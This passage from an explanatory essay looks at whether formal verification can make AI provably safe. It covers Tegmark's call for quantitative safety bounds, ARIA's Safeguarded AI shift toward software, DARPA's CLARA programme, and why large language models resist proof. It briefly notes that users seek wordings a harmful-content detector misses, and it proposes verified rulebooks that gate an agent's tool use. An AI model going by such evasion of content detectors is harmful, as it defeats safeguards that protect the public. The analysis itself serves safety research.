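The two sides also disagree about whether a probability counts as a guarantee. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes systems that meet their specification with a guaranteed probability. Dickson answers such claims by arguing that failure rates for physical systems are always estimates. He is right about the miss rate of a concept encoder, which can only be estimated.

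In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that the law should prohibit artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it prohibits the sale of drugs without them. The comparison supports requiring risk measurements better than it supports requiring formal proofs, since drug companies establish safety through clinical trials. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likes using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

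Dalrymple's research programme has since moved towards software. He directs Safeguarded AI at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), he says the programme stopped selecting a team for one of its main parts and widened the remaining work from controlling physical systems to mathematical assurance in general, including software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity as the main application since May 2026 and attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI. The change moves the programme towards problems where exact specifications are easier to write, though it is not a concession to Dickson. According to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), Dalrymple has said that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time.

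### Large language models

CMR's proofs depend on a short list of rules and a finite set of labels, and a large language model has neither. It generates text one token at a time, so forbidding a single token does little to restrict the meaning of the whole text. To forbid "instructions for building a weapon", an engineer would need a detector for such instructions. The detector would miss some of them, and some users would look for wordings that it misses.

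General network verifiers cannot fill the gap either. The winner of the 2026 competition left more than a third of the queries about small vision transformers undecided. These networks use the same basic architecture as language models, but even a small language model today, with a billion parameters, is about 13,000 times larger.

A more realistic use is to place a small verified component between a language model and its tools. For example, a CMR-style rulebook could decide whether an AI agent may send a file, and a proof could show that it never approves a file labelled "confidential". The proof would not cover the classifier that assigns the label, and it would apply only to files that have to pass through the rulebook.

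Current research programmes mostly try to verify something other than the language model itself. The *Singapore Consensus* lists converting learned algorithms into formally verified code as a research direction. Tegmark describes a toy case in which an automated method turned a network that had learned to add into a Python program. A proof in the verification language Dafny then showed that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The *Singapore Consensus* also gives an example of this approach's limit. A physicist can write down a rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered, but not the algorithm she uses to recognise her mother. Recognising a pedestrian is like recognising one's mother in this respect.

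ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* proposes tools with which large numbers of AI agents would produce formally verified software. The proofs would cover the programs, not the agents that wrote them. The American defence research agency DARPA is funding an approach closer to CMR. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that the agency's CLARA programme aims to integrate machine learning tightly with automated reasoning, including neural networks with logic programs. DARPA officials think the usual alternative of attaching a reasoning tool to a finished language model is too weak a basis for assurance. The programme only began inviting proposals in February 2026.
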